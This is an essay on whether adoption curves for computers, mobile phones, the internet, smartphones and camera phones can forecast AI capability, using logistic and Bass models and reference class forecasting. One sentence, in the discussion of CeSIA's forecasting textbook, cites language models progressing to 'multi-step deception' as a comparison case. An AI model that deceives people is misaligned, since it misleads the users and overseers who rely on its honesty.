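# Can smartphone, internet and camera-phone adoption curves forecast AI progress?

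## The argument from gadget adoption to AI progress

New consumer products tend to spread in much the same way. A few enthusiasts buy first, most people follow over some years, and then growth slows because nearly everyone who wants the product already has it. An adoption curve plots the share of potential users who have or use a product over time. Researchers have drawn these curves for telephones, televisions, computers, the internet and smartphones, and they usually find an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function. For about twenty years, writers on artificial intelligence have used these histories as evidence about how soon machines will match people, whether progress will stall, and how long the economic effects will take.

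Writers who draw on these histories disagree about what they imply. In July 2024 the technology columnist John Naughton argued in the Guardian that AI will stagnate as well, reasoning from an iPhone that had barely improved. His point about phones was well founded. Evans had described the same slowdown in 2017 in *The end of smartphone innovation*, when he expected Apple's next redesign to be "just" another iPhone and found nothing world-changing in the new version of Android.

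Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, wrote *The next decades might be wild* (2022), a speculative history of the coming decades that assumes enough computing power for transformative AI will exist by about 2036. To make this history believable, he asks what someone in 1990 or 2000 would have thought of a prediction that smartphones and computers would outnumber humans by 2020. The prediction would have sounded wild, but by his account it came true. He argues that readers therefore shouldn't dismiss the idea that human-level AIs will outnumber humans in 2050 merely because it sounds wild too.

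The comparison with phones made Hobbhahn's AI scenario easier to believe, but it didn't determine the scenario's dates. He accepted a commenter's correction that the computer's rise began around 1980 and so took forty years rather than thirty, which made the historical analogy slower. His AI forecast moved the other way. In April 2023 he added that his AI timelines were too long, and in a later review of the post he expected almost everything in it to take about half the time he had given.

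The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used adoption times more boldly, as evidence that technical change as a whole is accelerating. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) said that the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of the US population and the Web took seven years. In a reply to a critic in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), a writer who is evidently Kurzweil concedes that nobody should extend the line on his best-known plot, which puts evolutionary and technical milestones on two logarithmic axes. He recommends using his chart of adoption times to extend the trend instead. DeSilver (2014) reports in *Chart of the Week*, written for the Pew Research Center, that Kurzweil expects the acceleration to lead human and machine intelligence to merge around 2045.

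The intervals on that chart run from a product's appearance to its use by a quarter of Americans. Even if they shrank to zero, so that a thinking machine reached a quarter of Americans on the day it went on sale, we could not use the chart to predict when that day would come.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, expects change to be slow. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, blames bad predictions on people who jump from one clock to another:

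- New research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. Brooks follows neural networks from the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, through the version that became standard in 1960, to the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 and the language models of a decade later.
- Hype moves in months. In mid-2025 no San Francisco bus carried an advertisement for AI agents; a year later it was hard to find an AI advertisement on a bus that was about anything else.
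- Deployment at scale takes twenty years or more even for software, which costs nothing to copy. Bell Labs began the Unix operating system in 1969, its free descendant Linux appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. Hardware takes longer.
- Reshaping an economy takes over fifty years of continuous deployment. His cases include domestic electrification, air travel and container shipping.

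A reader commented that the cycles are getting shorter, perhaps ten years now where the car took fifty. Brooks replied that this is the "this time is different" mistake, which people made in every one of his examples. That reply seems too quick, because Kurzweil's figures give the suggestion some support by showing later devices spreading faster, and Brooks gives a handful of striking cases and no count. His separation of the clocks is still useful whatever one thinks of the durations, because only the research clock bears on when a machine first manages a task. Language models already work, and Brooks says the period after a solid demonstration is often a gold rush, with major tweaks every six months or so. Someone could accept everything he writes about deployment and still expect AI systems to improve very quickly.

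### Adoption and capability

Capability is what a system can do in a test, regardless of who uses it. Capability arrival is the date when any system first does a stated task at a stated level. Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology among people or firms. The diffusion lag is the time between capability arrival and a stated level of use, such as half of households.

A technology is invented, demonstrated, made good enough to be useful, put on general sale, and then taken up by a growing number of users. The Web went through the early stages in about two years. Tim Berners-Lee sketched it in 1989 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, built it late in 1990, and people outside CERN could use it from August 1991, as DeSilver recounts. Most of the waiting came afterwards, as people got connected. With driverless cars, much of the delay fell between the demonstration and a version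 that could carry paying passengers. In 1987 Brooks attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway outside Munich, and the driverless taxis he now rides in San Francisco are still few beside the city's ordinary cars. An adoption curve for driverless taxis would leave out most of this history, because it starts when there is something to adopt.

Adoption has to level off because it is a share, which cannot pass 100%, and each new user leaves fewer people left to adopt. If 90 households in 100 own a smartphone, ten remain to buy their first, and some of those don't want one. We can predict this without knowing anything about phones, because the limit is the number of households.

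The number of potential users does not limit an AI system's capability. A system that can prove a new theorem has that capability even if nobody uses it, and a chatbot that cannot prove the theorem does not gain the ability by having a billion users. Charts of AI test results often look like S-curves because scores on a particular test flatten as they near 100%, but a harder test starts a new curve. The number of machines is separate from both adoption and capability. Hobbhahn compared the number of phones and computers with the number of human-level AIs. People can own several phones each, so the population does not cap the number of devices. His comparison shows that copies of a working device can multiply beyond what people expect, but it gives no reason to think that somebody will build the first human-level AI by any given year.

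None of this means that AI capability will rise forever. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, estimates that the computing power used for leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2010 and predicts that physical, thermodynamic or economic constraints will eventually end such growth. A forecaster who relies on these constraints has to study chips, electricity and budgets, because the saturation of the phone market doesn't show when they will take effect.

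Users do affect capability indirectly, because their payments buy computing power. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put raw computing power first among the ingredients of AI progress when he spoke to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, in February 2026. He also said that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year since 2023, and that this could not continue forever because GDP is limited. If customers or their money ran out, spending on training might slow, and capability with it. This is the best case I can construct for a link between adoption and capability, and it yields a limit on spending. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast, which estimates how much computation human-level AI needs by comparison with the brain, includes such a limit. According to CeSIA, Cotra capped the cost of a training run at 1% of the largest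 country's GDP, a figure that does not depend on how phones spread.

Slow uptake can also make AI look less capable than it is. Amodei described one fast exponential in what the models can do and another, downstream of it, in their spread through the economy. Patel, his interviewer, suspected that people use diffusion as an excuse when a model can't do the job. He argued that AIs should be far easier to take on than humans, since an AI can read a company's messages and files in minutes and a firm can copy one that has proved itself. Firms hire humans all the time, so if they hesitate to take on AIs, he reasoned, the AIs probably lack something. Amodei replied that any developer can easily set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, yet large enterprises still adopt it months later than start-ups because lawyers, security staff and compliance officers must clear it first.

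Both can be right about different products. Low use can mean that a system is weak or that customers are slow to adopt it. The adoption curve looks the same in either case, so a forecaster can only tell which by testing the system.

### The premises

Written out, the argument from gadgets to AI progress goes like this:

1. Phones, computers and similar gadgets followed S-curves.
2. AI is like those gadgets in the respect that produced the S-curves.
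3. So AI capability will follow an S-curve with similar timing, or will stop at a comparable ceiling.

The premise about gadgets is roughly true, but the usual charts of products like telephones, televisions and cell phones make it look stronger than it is because they include only successes. Brooks mentions several products that failed, including Hyperloop, a scheme for very fast travel through tubes, whose companies have all shut down. Forecasting how a new technology will fare requires a sample that includes such failures.

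The premise that "gadgets followed S-curves" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the share of people who own them levelled off, or that the products stopped getting much better. Naughton's iPhone example is about the second, while Kurzweil and Hobbhahn rely on the spread of devices. Product improvement is at least closer to AI capability than ownership is, so Naughton's version should be assessed separately. It depends on why phones stopped getting much better and whether the same causes apply to AI.

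The argument depends mostly on the premise that AI is like earlier gadgets. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst and the author of the 2017 essay on smartphones, accepts that comparison for business but comes close to denying it for capability. He holds that a new platform reshapes the technology industry every ten to fifteen years, and in *AI eats the world* (Evans, 2026) he lists mainframes, PCs, the web, smartphones and now generative AI. But in an earlier edition of the same presentation, *AI Eats the World* (Evans, 2025), he notes that with PCs, the web and smartphones, people knew the physical limits of what could happen in the next year, whereas nobody knows how much better large language models could get.

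Even if AI progress did resemble gadget adoption, that would tell us little about where it will level off, because the early part of an S-curve looks much the same whether it will flatten soon or at ten times the current level. For phones the ceiling was easy to guess, since there are only so many people to sell to. For AI it might be below human performance on some task or far above it, and an S-curve is compatible with both. People who cite the S-curve as a reason to expect AI to stall soon are assuming a low ceiling that the curve itself doesn't imply.

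The argument often comes with a weaker claim, that the use of AI will spread through the population as gadgets did. This claim is much more promising because it concerns the same quantity as the gadget curves, a share of users, and some of the same causes apply: prices fall, people copy their neighbours and colleagues, and the supply of new users eventually runs out. Amodei, who expects AI to diffuse much faster than any previous technology, and Brooks, who expects diffusion to take decades, disagree about this weaker claim. Much of the case for treating AI as "normal technology" also concerns this claim. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who holds that position, wrote in September 2026 that he expects no sudden jump even from full automation of individual tasks. Evidence about past diffusion can help to decide between these views, but the date on which an AI first does some task is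 a separate matter.

### Reference class forecasting

People who forecast from past cases often appeal to a respectable method that has stricter rules than most forecasts from gadget adoption curves follow. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in the late 1970s. Kahneman often illustrated it with a team he had belonged to, which was writing a school curriculum. The members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

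The members based their own guess on the details of the plan, an approach Kahneman called the inside view. The expert's recollection gave the outside view, which ignores those details and relies on the statistics of similar cases. A reference class is the set of similar past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to predict a new one.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had records of 58 rail projects, which overran their budgets by about 45% on average. When consultants applied the method to a proposed Edinburgh tram line in 2004, the estimate rose from £320 million to £400 million to keep the risk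 of overrun to one in five. These figures come from many projects of the same kind, with the same outcome recorded for each.

Forecasts of AI rarely have anything like that. CeSIA's textbook teaches a looser version, in which a forecaster averages three to five similar historical examples to get a baseline, and the examples may come from different classes. To estimate how fast AI might go from safe to dangerous, it combines the time language models took to progress from basic text to multi-step deception, the passage of nuclear technology from peaceful to military use, and the spread of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. It suggests two to five years. But the average has little support, because the three processes are unlike each other and have different end points. The nuclear example is also an odd choice, because the atomic bomb came before the first civil power stations.

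Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has complained about this slide. In Kokotajlo (2019), *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, he reviewed the results of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and at the time he urged his colleagues to take the outside view far more often. Two years later, in Kokotajlo (2021), *Taboo "Outside View"*, he recommended dropping the phrase because people had come to use it for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, hunches that something sounds too weird, and gut adjustments against bias. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class at all, and he worried that the original method's good reputation carries over to the others. He uses "analogy" for something like a reference class but with lower standards, where the sample can be small and the similarities weaker.

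Some readers thought Kokotajlo went too far. One reviewer found the broad distinction useful in daily reasoning and objected that people also misuse words like "truth" without giving them up. Another kept both terms to contrast looking at patterns with looking at mechanisms. Kokotajlo held to his position. The dispute over the phrase matters much less here than the difference between a reference class and an analogy. Four or five gadgets that a writer remembers, all of them successes, are an analogy. One usable check for a reference class is whether the new case differs from its members no more than they differ from one another. A tram line in Edinburgh easily passes this check among rail projects, but a system that writes software and proves theorems fails it when grouped with the telephone, the television and the cell phone.

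Even a forecaster with plenty of data has to choose which class to put the new case in, and any case belongs to many. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that it applies in some form to every account of probability, except those so empty that they give no guidance, though some had hoped it applied only to accounts that define probability as a frequency. In his view, probability is fundamentally conditional on a description of the case, and no case has a single correct description.

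If AI is classed as a communication device, Kurzweil's chart suggests that it will be everywhere within a few years. If it is classed as business software, Brooks's figure of twenty years applies, and if it is classed as a technology that reshapes economies, it will take more than fifty. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Compaction is the New 640K*, a newsletter essay, compares AI to the personal computer, which took 45 years to climb its ladder, and concludes that AI, four years in, has barely reached the first rung. Evans and Torenberg (2025), in *AI Eats the World*, a podcast discussion, ask whether AI is just another platform shift or something closer to electricity or computing. One of Kokotajlo's sample sentences has a speaker torn between seeing AI as a technology and seeing it as a new intelligent species, which would have no adoption curve. Most of the spread in these forecasts, from a few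 years to half a century, comes from the choice of category, which the forecaster made before looking at any data about AI.

### Three tests of a comparison

The reference class problem has no general solution, but three tests identify most of the bad reference classes.

A reference class should record the same outcome that the forecaster wants to predict. Flyvbjerg, for example, used past cost overruns to predict cost overruns. Gadget adoption curves record shares of users, so they are evidence about how many people will use AI in a given year. They can't be used to predict when an AI will first match a radiologist or a novelist, because they contain no dates of that kind. A forecaster could instead use the time from first demonstration to useful performance for technologies such as speech recognition or driverless cars, which at least is the right kind of data.

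The same cause should also shape both curves, because curves that look alike for unrelated reasons can't be used to forecast each other. Phone adoption slowed because few new buyers were left. Anyone who expects AI progress to slow needs to identify a cause that limits capability, such as a shortage of computing power, data or money, and estimate when it will take effect. A good argument from phones would have to name something that held back phones and also holds back AI models. This test is harder to apply than the one about outcomes, because people dispute what drives AI progress.

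Finally, someone should already have used the reference class to make forecasts and checked the results. Kurzweil told an audience in 2006 that he had been forecasting exponential trends for twenty years and that the forecasts had been very accurate. His examples were the price of computation, the cost of reading DNA and the resolution of brain scans. These are performance trends, which track technical quality or cost over time. Even a good record on them doesn't show that people can reliably forecast adoption curves or the date when humans and machines will merge. Testing adoption curves requires forecasts made while a product was still spreading, before anyone could see where its curve would flatten. Fitting an S-curve to the complete data shows only that the formula is flexible enough to fit.

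## Smartphones and the internet: how adoption spread and how well it was forecast

Phones and the internet have fuller adoption records than most products, and many people tried to forecast their adoption as it happened. If adoption curves can't predict the growth of these products, they are unlikely to predict more remote cases such as AI progress. The figures here are mostly American because the United States has long runs of survey data.

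### The adoption record

In 1983 the pollster Louis Harris asked American adults whether they had a home computer and used it to send information over a telephone line. The answers implied that 1.4% were online, as Pew Research Center recounted in 2014. Pew's first survey, in 1995, found 14% online, and 42% of adults had never heard of the internet. By 2000 the share online was 52%, and it is now 97%, according to Pew's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026). Internet use therefore passed 10% before the 1995 survey, probably not long before, and passed 50% around the start of 2000.

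Mobile phones took longer to catch on. Commercial service began in October 1983 and took almost four years to reach a million subscribers, according to the trade paper RCR Wireless News. *Competition in the Mobile Communications Industry* (Anderson 1995), testimony from the US government's audit office, reports 340,000 subscribers in 1985, 5.3 million in 1990 and over 25 million in February 1995. That month the industry announced that one in ten Americans used a cellular phone, and the FCC, the US communications regulator, cited this in its own report. Pew found that 53% of adults had a cell phone in 2000.

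Pew first asked about smartphones in May 2011, when 35% of adults owned one. Ownership first passed half in January 2013, at 51%, and has been 91% in each of the last three years, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026). The date when ownership reached 10% is a guess. *How Long Until 50% Use of AI?* (2025), a post on the telecoms blog IP Carrier, puts it in 2009, which is plausible, but Pew's series starts too late to confirm it.

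| | First demonstration | On general sale | Use by 10% | Use by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer | 1970s hobbyist machines | 1981 (IBM PC) | 1983 to 1989, depending on the survey | August 2000 (households) |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | October 1983 | February 1995 (subscribers per head) | 2000 (adults) |
| Internet | 1969 (ARPANET, the US research network it grew from) | August 1991 (public web) | shortly before 1995 (adults) | 2000 (adults), September 2001 (households) |
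| Smartphone | 1992 (IBM's Simon, a prototype) | 1994 (Simon), mid-2007 (iPhone) | perhaps 2009 | January 2013 (adults) |

Phones and web browsers have no date for useful performance because nobody set a test they had to pass to count as useful. The date when home computers reached 10% adoption is uncertain. Harris found that 10% of adults had one in 1983, while *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* (Newburger, 2001), a Census Bureau report, gives 8.2% of households in 1984 and 15.0% in 1989.

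Adoption figures differ considerably depending on whether they count adults or households. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, measured internet adoption in four ways for September 2001. It found that 50.5% of households had a connection, 56.7% of people lived in such a household, 43.6% of people went online at home and 53.9% went online somewhere. The highest and lowest figures are 13 points apart. Household connections had grown by nine points in the previous thirteen months, so the choice of measure could easily move the date when adoption reached 50% by a year or more.

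Mobile phones have the same problem. The FCC counted 109 million wireless users in 2000, about 39% of the population but about 52% of adults, and the adult share agrees well with Pew's. ADTmag's *ATT CEO aims to convert wireless cynics* (2003) reports that John Zeglis, the head of AT&T Wireless, put adoption in 2002 at 45% of the whole population. On that basis, the halfway date falls about three years later than on Pew's.

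Comparisons between products often mix these measures. The chart accompanying Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2026) combines more than a dozen sources, and it measures cellular phones by share of households but smartphones by share of adults. A household counts as soon as one member has a phone, so the chart overstates early cellular phone adoption relative to smartphone adoption. The two measures converge as adoption nears 100%. Axios' *Smartphones run this town* (2026) gives a census figure of 93% of households with a smartphone in 2024, against Pew's 91% of adults.

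### Where to start the clock

The diffusion lag also depends on the date chosen for the product's arrival. Hobbhahn's corrected start date for the computer lengthened its measured rise by ten years.

The choice of start date matters much more for smartphones. Half of American adults had one about five and a half years after the first iPhone, but more than eighteen years after IBM began selling Simon, a phone with a touchscreen and email. For the internet, a forecaster can count 31 years from the first ARPANET link in 1969, eleven from Berners-Lee's proposal for the web, or nine from the web's public release. Counting seven years from 1993 is also defensible, because CERN gave the web's technology away that year and Mosaic, the first popular browser, appeared, according to Pew Research Center's timeline of the web. Mobile phones took 17 years from the first commercial service and 27 from the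 handset that Martin Cooper invented at Motorola in 1973. They took more than fifty from the basic idea, which Bell Labs engineers had worked out by 1947, according to *McCaw/AT&T History*, a company history on the website of WINLAB, a Rutgers University laboratory.

IP Carrier's blog post measures adoption from the IBM PC, the web and the iPhone because these were the versions that ordinary people, rather than hobbyists, adopted. By this count, reaching half adoption took 19 years for computers, nine for the internet and six for smartphones. The rule is sensible for a historian, but a forecaster can't apply it without knowing which version of a product will take off. In 2006, a forecaster could reasonably have dated the start of the smartphone era from the BlackBerry. The post measures AI adoption from the release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and measuring from ChatGPT's release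 in late 2022 would shift all its AI dates by more than two years.

Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, propose that adoption of a new technology takes off when it performs about as well as the one it replaces, which would let forecasters estimate the start date in advance. To test this, they compared how much music and video a dollar could deliver over the internet with how much it could deliver by posting CDs and DVDs. In both cases, internet delivery took off at roughly the time it overtook the post on this measure. Two cases, both about the internet replacing the post, can't support a general rule.

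### The logistic and Bass models

Two formulas dominate attempts to forecast these curves. The logistic function assumes that people adopt a product because others have it. Call the share of people who have it F and the ceiling K. Each year's growth is then

growth in F = r × F × (1 − F/K)

where r is the growth rate at the very beginning. When F is small, the bracket is close to 1 and use grows by a steady percentage, like money earning interest. As F approaches K the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth dies away. The solution is F = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where t is the year and m is the midpoint, the year in which F reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. A forecaster has to estimate r, m and K.

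A logistic curve can't start from zero, because with no users there is nobody to imitate. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, dealt with this in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). He supposed that some people buy because of outside influence, such as advertising, and others because they imitate earlier buyers. Among those who will eventually buy but haven't yet, the fraction who buy in a given year is

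p + q × F

where p measures outside influence, q measures imitation, and F is now the share of eventual buyers who already own the product. A 1990 meta-analysis by Fareena Sultan, John Farley and Donald Lehmann found average values of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, and with those numbers a launch goes like this:

- In year one nobody owns the product, so only p matters and 3% of eventual buyers buy it.
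- In year two the fraction is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.03, or about 4.1%. Applied to the remaining 97%, it adds 4.0 points and brings the total to 7.0%.
- In year three it is about 5.7% of the remaining 93%, which brings the total to 12.3%.
- Yearly sales peak in year eight, at about 11% of eventual buyers, and then fall because few are left.

When p is zero, Bass's formula becomes the logistic. Both formulas need a ceiling, which here is the number of eventual buyers. A good fit also doesn't prove that imitation caused the growth. Benson and Magee point out that nearly all modern theories of adoption produce an S-curve, but for different reasons. Falling prices could also produce one, as one income group after another becomes able to afford the product.

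### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Suppose the number of people using a product doubles every year at first. One forecaster expects everyone to have it eventually and puts the midpoint in year 10, while another expects only half of people ever to have it and puts the midpoint in year 9.

| Year | Ceiling 100%, midpoint year 10 | Ceiling 50%, midpoint year 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0% | 2.9% |
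| 7 | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| 8 | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 49.2% |

In year 5 the two forecasts differ by a tenth of a point. A survey as large as Pew's latest, with 5,511 adults, couldn't distinguish them, because its margin of error on a share that small is roughly 0.6 points. By year 10 the forecasts are nearly 17 points apart. Far below the ceiling, F is approximately K × 2^(t − m). Halving the ceiling K halves every early value, and moving the midpoint m a year earlier doubles it, so the two changes cancel. Early data therefore fix the combination of ceiling and midpoint but barely constrain either one separately.

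Fitting a logistic curve to early adoption data can badly underestimate later growth, as the mobile phone industry's own figures show. Microwave Journal's *The Commercial Market* reported 44.0 million US subscribers at the end of 1996, 17% of the population. The industry had added about 9.65 million in 1995 and 10.25 million in 1996, so annual additions had almost stopped growing, which happens near the midpoint of a logistic curve. The logistic curve through the year-end totals for 1994, 1995 and 1996 has a ceiling of about 76 million subscribers, under 30% of the population, but there were 109 million by 2000. Half a million more sign-ups in 1996 would have raised the calculated ceiling to about 86 million.

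In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997), Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations and refitted it as later observations came in. The estimated ceiling tended to be close to the latest observed total and to rise with it. On average, a 10% increase in observed penetration went with a 5% higher ceiling, a 10% lower q and a 15% higher p. They found much the same pattern in simulated data that followed the Bass model apart from random noise, so a wrong formula can't be the explanation. The data contain too little information to estimate all the parameters precisely. In conditions typical of marketing studies, the method could underestimate the ceiling by 20%.

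More elaborate formulas haven't solved this. In *Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation* (2006), Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam found that researchers had established the main models by 1970 and had mostly added flexibility since, with few questions resolved. Alpay and Alpay run into a similar difficulty in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) with their own model, which they test largely on synthetic data. They recommend taking measurements both early and late in the process, which helps in studying past adoption, but forecasters don't yet have the late measurements.

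Real adoption also pauses and restarts. Smartphone ownership in Pew's surveys rose only from 56% in May 2013 to 59% in December 2014, then reached 67% four months later. A curve fitted that winter would probably have put the ceiling near 60%. Internet use stayed between 74% and 76% from 2007 to 2010 before climbing again. Age explains much of that pause. In 2010, 92% of adults under 30 were online but only 43% of those aged 65 and over, so most of the later growth had to come from older people.

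Home broadband adoption also paused, at around 60% of adults from 2009 to 2011, and then rose to 80% by 2023. Growth now seems to have stopped rather than paused, with adoption at 78% in 2026. About 16% of adults own a smartphone but have no broadband at home, so smartphones may be keeping broadband adoption from rising further. Nobody could have worked this out from broadband subscriptions in September 2007, when broadband had just reached half of adults and the iPhone was a few months old.

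### Forecasts made at the time

A famous forecast held that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000. IEEE-USA InSight, an engineers' magazine, attributes it to a 1983 study by the consultancy McKinsey for AT&T, and reports that the country passed 900,000 subscribers in 1987 and had 109 million in 2000. By these figures, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 120.

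The story is poorly sourced, though. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* dates the McKinsey study to 1980. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024), from the newsletter So What?, describes 900,000 as a worldwide forecast. WINLAB's company history doesn't mention McKinsey. In its account, AT&T filed the projection with the FCC, and Craig McCaw, who ran a small cable television company, came across it in 1981, so he can't have been reading a study from 1983. He thought 900,000 subscribers sounded like an excellent business, bought licences, and used AT&T's figures to persuade banks to lend him more. The forecast helped make McCaw's fortune in this version, whereas in another it put AT&T off mobile phones. The story can serve as an illustration but shouldn't count as a data point.

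The origin of a Motorola forecast is much clearer. Time's *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be* traces it to a November 1980 trade magazine, which gave a figure of 207,399 phones in ten large US markets in 2000. It is unclear whether this meant sales or subscribers. Even if those markets held only a quarter of the country's 109 million users, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 130, although Motorola knew as much about mobile phones as anyone. According to RCR Wireless News, other early forecasters assumed that 1% or 2% of people would ever subscribe and expected fewer than a million subscribers by 1990. The actual number was 5.3 million. Analysts' new forecasts in 1993, after a decade of growth, were also far too low.

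These forecasters mostly underestimated how many people would eventually use a cellphone. They pictured an expensive telephone in a businessman's car and estimated how many businessmen would want one. According to Time, this was because Motorola couldn't foresee how mass production would cut prices, or how the break-up of AT&T would increase competition. Even good evidence about current customers could be misleading. In 1995, the technology forecasters Vanston and Rogers still described cellular as a premium, niche service, because people used their landlines five times as much and new subscribers were using their cellphones sparingly. Five years later, half of adults had a cellphone.

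Extending the growth rate would have worked better. Anderson testified that growth was 40% to 50% a year over the five years to 1995. Continuing that from 25 million gives 134 to 190 million subscribers by early 2000, compared with the FCC's count of 109 million. Zeglis gave a lower count of 74 million for the start of that year, which would make the projection as much as two and a half times too high. That error is still large, and it would have grown quickly, since the same trend exceeds the entire US population a few years later.

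Forecasts for smartphones were closer, partly because analysts made them later in the product's life and over shorter periods. In April 2011 the research firm Gartner forecast about 1.1 billion smartphone sales worldwide in 2015, and actual sales were about 1.4 billion. Gartner was much less accurate about which phones people would buy. It predicted that Microsoft's system would have nearly a fifth of the market, but the system ended up with a few per cent at most.

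The venture capital firm a16z, by contrast, overestimated adoption in *What's Next in Computing?*, predicting that 80% of the global population would have a smartphone by 2020. Evans's *What comes after smartphones?* (December 2020) put the number at over four billion people (quoted in the forum post *The Modern Point of View and the New Order*, 2020). That is little more than half of the world's population but about three-quarters of its adults, so the same forecast made about adults would have been nearly right.

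### Predicting one gadget from the others

A reference class should at least be useful for forecasting its own members. One simple check is to predict how long each product took to reach half of Americans from the average time for the other three. The start dates used here are those most favourable to a tidy pattern: 1981 for the IBM PC, 1983 for commercial mobile service, 1991 for the public web and 2007 for the iPhone. The averages predict 11 years for the home computer, which took 19; 11 for the mobile phone, which took 17; 14 for the internet, which took nine; and 15 for the smartphone, which took about six. A forecaster using this method in 2007, when data on all three earlier products were available, would have expected half of Americans to own a smartphone in 2022, nine years too late.

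A forecaster who noticed that adoption times were getting shorter would have predicted the iPhone's spread better. But that trend depends on the start dates. Counted from the IBM Simon in 1994, the smartphone took about as long to spread as the home computer, and the acceleration disappears.

Smartphones also spread fast after 2007 partly because most people already had cellphones. By that September, 76% of American adults had one, so buying a smartphone usually meant replacing a handset on an existing network. By contrast, most people needed a computer before they could use the early internet. Newburger found that fewer than half of households with a computer were online in 1997, and more than four in five were by 2000. How quickly people adopt something depends heavily on what they already own, which the dates on an adoption chart don't show.

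Forecasters who wait until 10% of people have a product can often predict when half will have it to within a few years, while those who start from its launch can easily be wrong by a decade. Mobile phones took about five years to go from 10% to 50%, the internet a little over five, and smartphones perhaps four. Home computers took somewhere between 11 and 17, so a rule of about five years fails for one of these four products. The rule also applies only to products that eventually reach 50%.

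## Camera phones and the iPod: why product specifications stop improving

Camera phones are an extreme case of people adopting something because of what they already own. Most buyers were replacing an old phone, and the new one came with a camera. Cameras therefore spread years before their pictures became good. Then the megapixel count, which manufacturers had used to sell these cameras, stopped rising, much as storage had on Apple's iPod. People who expect AI to level off often have this kind of plateau in mind, so its causes matter.

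### Cameras nobody asked for

*Smartphone imaging technology and its applications* (Blahnik and Schindelbeck, 2021) traces the camera phone to a 1994 patent by Nokia employees. In 1997 the entrepreneur Philippe Kahn connected a digital camera to his mobile phone and sent a picture of his newborn daughter to 2,000 people. The first camera phone on sale was Kyocera's VP-210, released in Japan in May 1999 for 40,000 yen (about $325), according to the Science Museum Group's *Kyocera 'Visualphone VP210' mobile video phone, 1999*. SoftBank's *World's First Mobile Phone with a Fully-integrated Camera Launched in Japan* (2021) instead names Sharp's J-SH04, released in November 2000, which let users attach photos to messages. It was a hit for J-Phone, the operator that sold it, and other Japanese operators soon copied it.

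The J-SH04's camera had 110,000 pixels, or 0.11 megapixels (MP). The table shows the camera resolution of notable later phones and the share of phones sold worldwide that had a camera.

| Year | Camera resolution | Phones sold with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.11 MP | |
| 2002 | 0.3 MP (first models in Europe and the US) | |
| 2003 | 1.3 MP (best Japanese model) | 16% |
| 2004 | | 14% or 38%, depending on the analyst |
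| 2005 | 2 MP (Nokia N90) | 38% |
| 2006 | 3.2 MP | 48% |
| 2007 | 5 MP on many phones | |
| 2010 | about 12 MP | 81% (forecast made in 2006) |

The two figures for 2004 come from rival research firms. Strategy Analytics counted 257 million camera phones that year, 38% of all handsets, according to Telecompaper's *257 million camera phones shipped in 2004* (2005). Gartner put the share at 14% for 2004 and 38% for 2005, as Fierce Network reported. Both firms agree that the share rose very fast. The 48% for 2006 and the forecast for 2010 are from Gartner's *Nearly 50 Percent of Worldwide Mobile Phones Will Have a Camera* (2006).

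Ownership lags share of sales because people keep their old phones for a while. Among American internet users, 3% owned a camera phone in 2003 and nearly 20% in 2004, according to Reviewed (2005). Pew Research Center found that 66% of cell phone owners took pictures with their phones in April 2009 and 76% a year later. About 82% of adults had a cell phone, so roughly 54% and then 62% of all adults took pictures with one. Camera phone use therefore passed 10% around 2004 and 50% by 2009, ten years after Kyocera's model went on sale.

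Few buyers outside Japan seem to have chosen a phone for its camera. In 2004 Forrester found that fewer than one in ten American subscribers considered a camera important when buying a phone. Gartner analyst Carolina Milanesi said that consumers expected one "whether they are interested in using it or not". Manufacturers could include a camera cheaply, and Gartner expected the cost of adding a one-megapixel camera to fall by more than half within four years.

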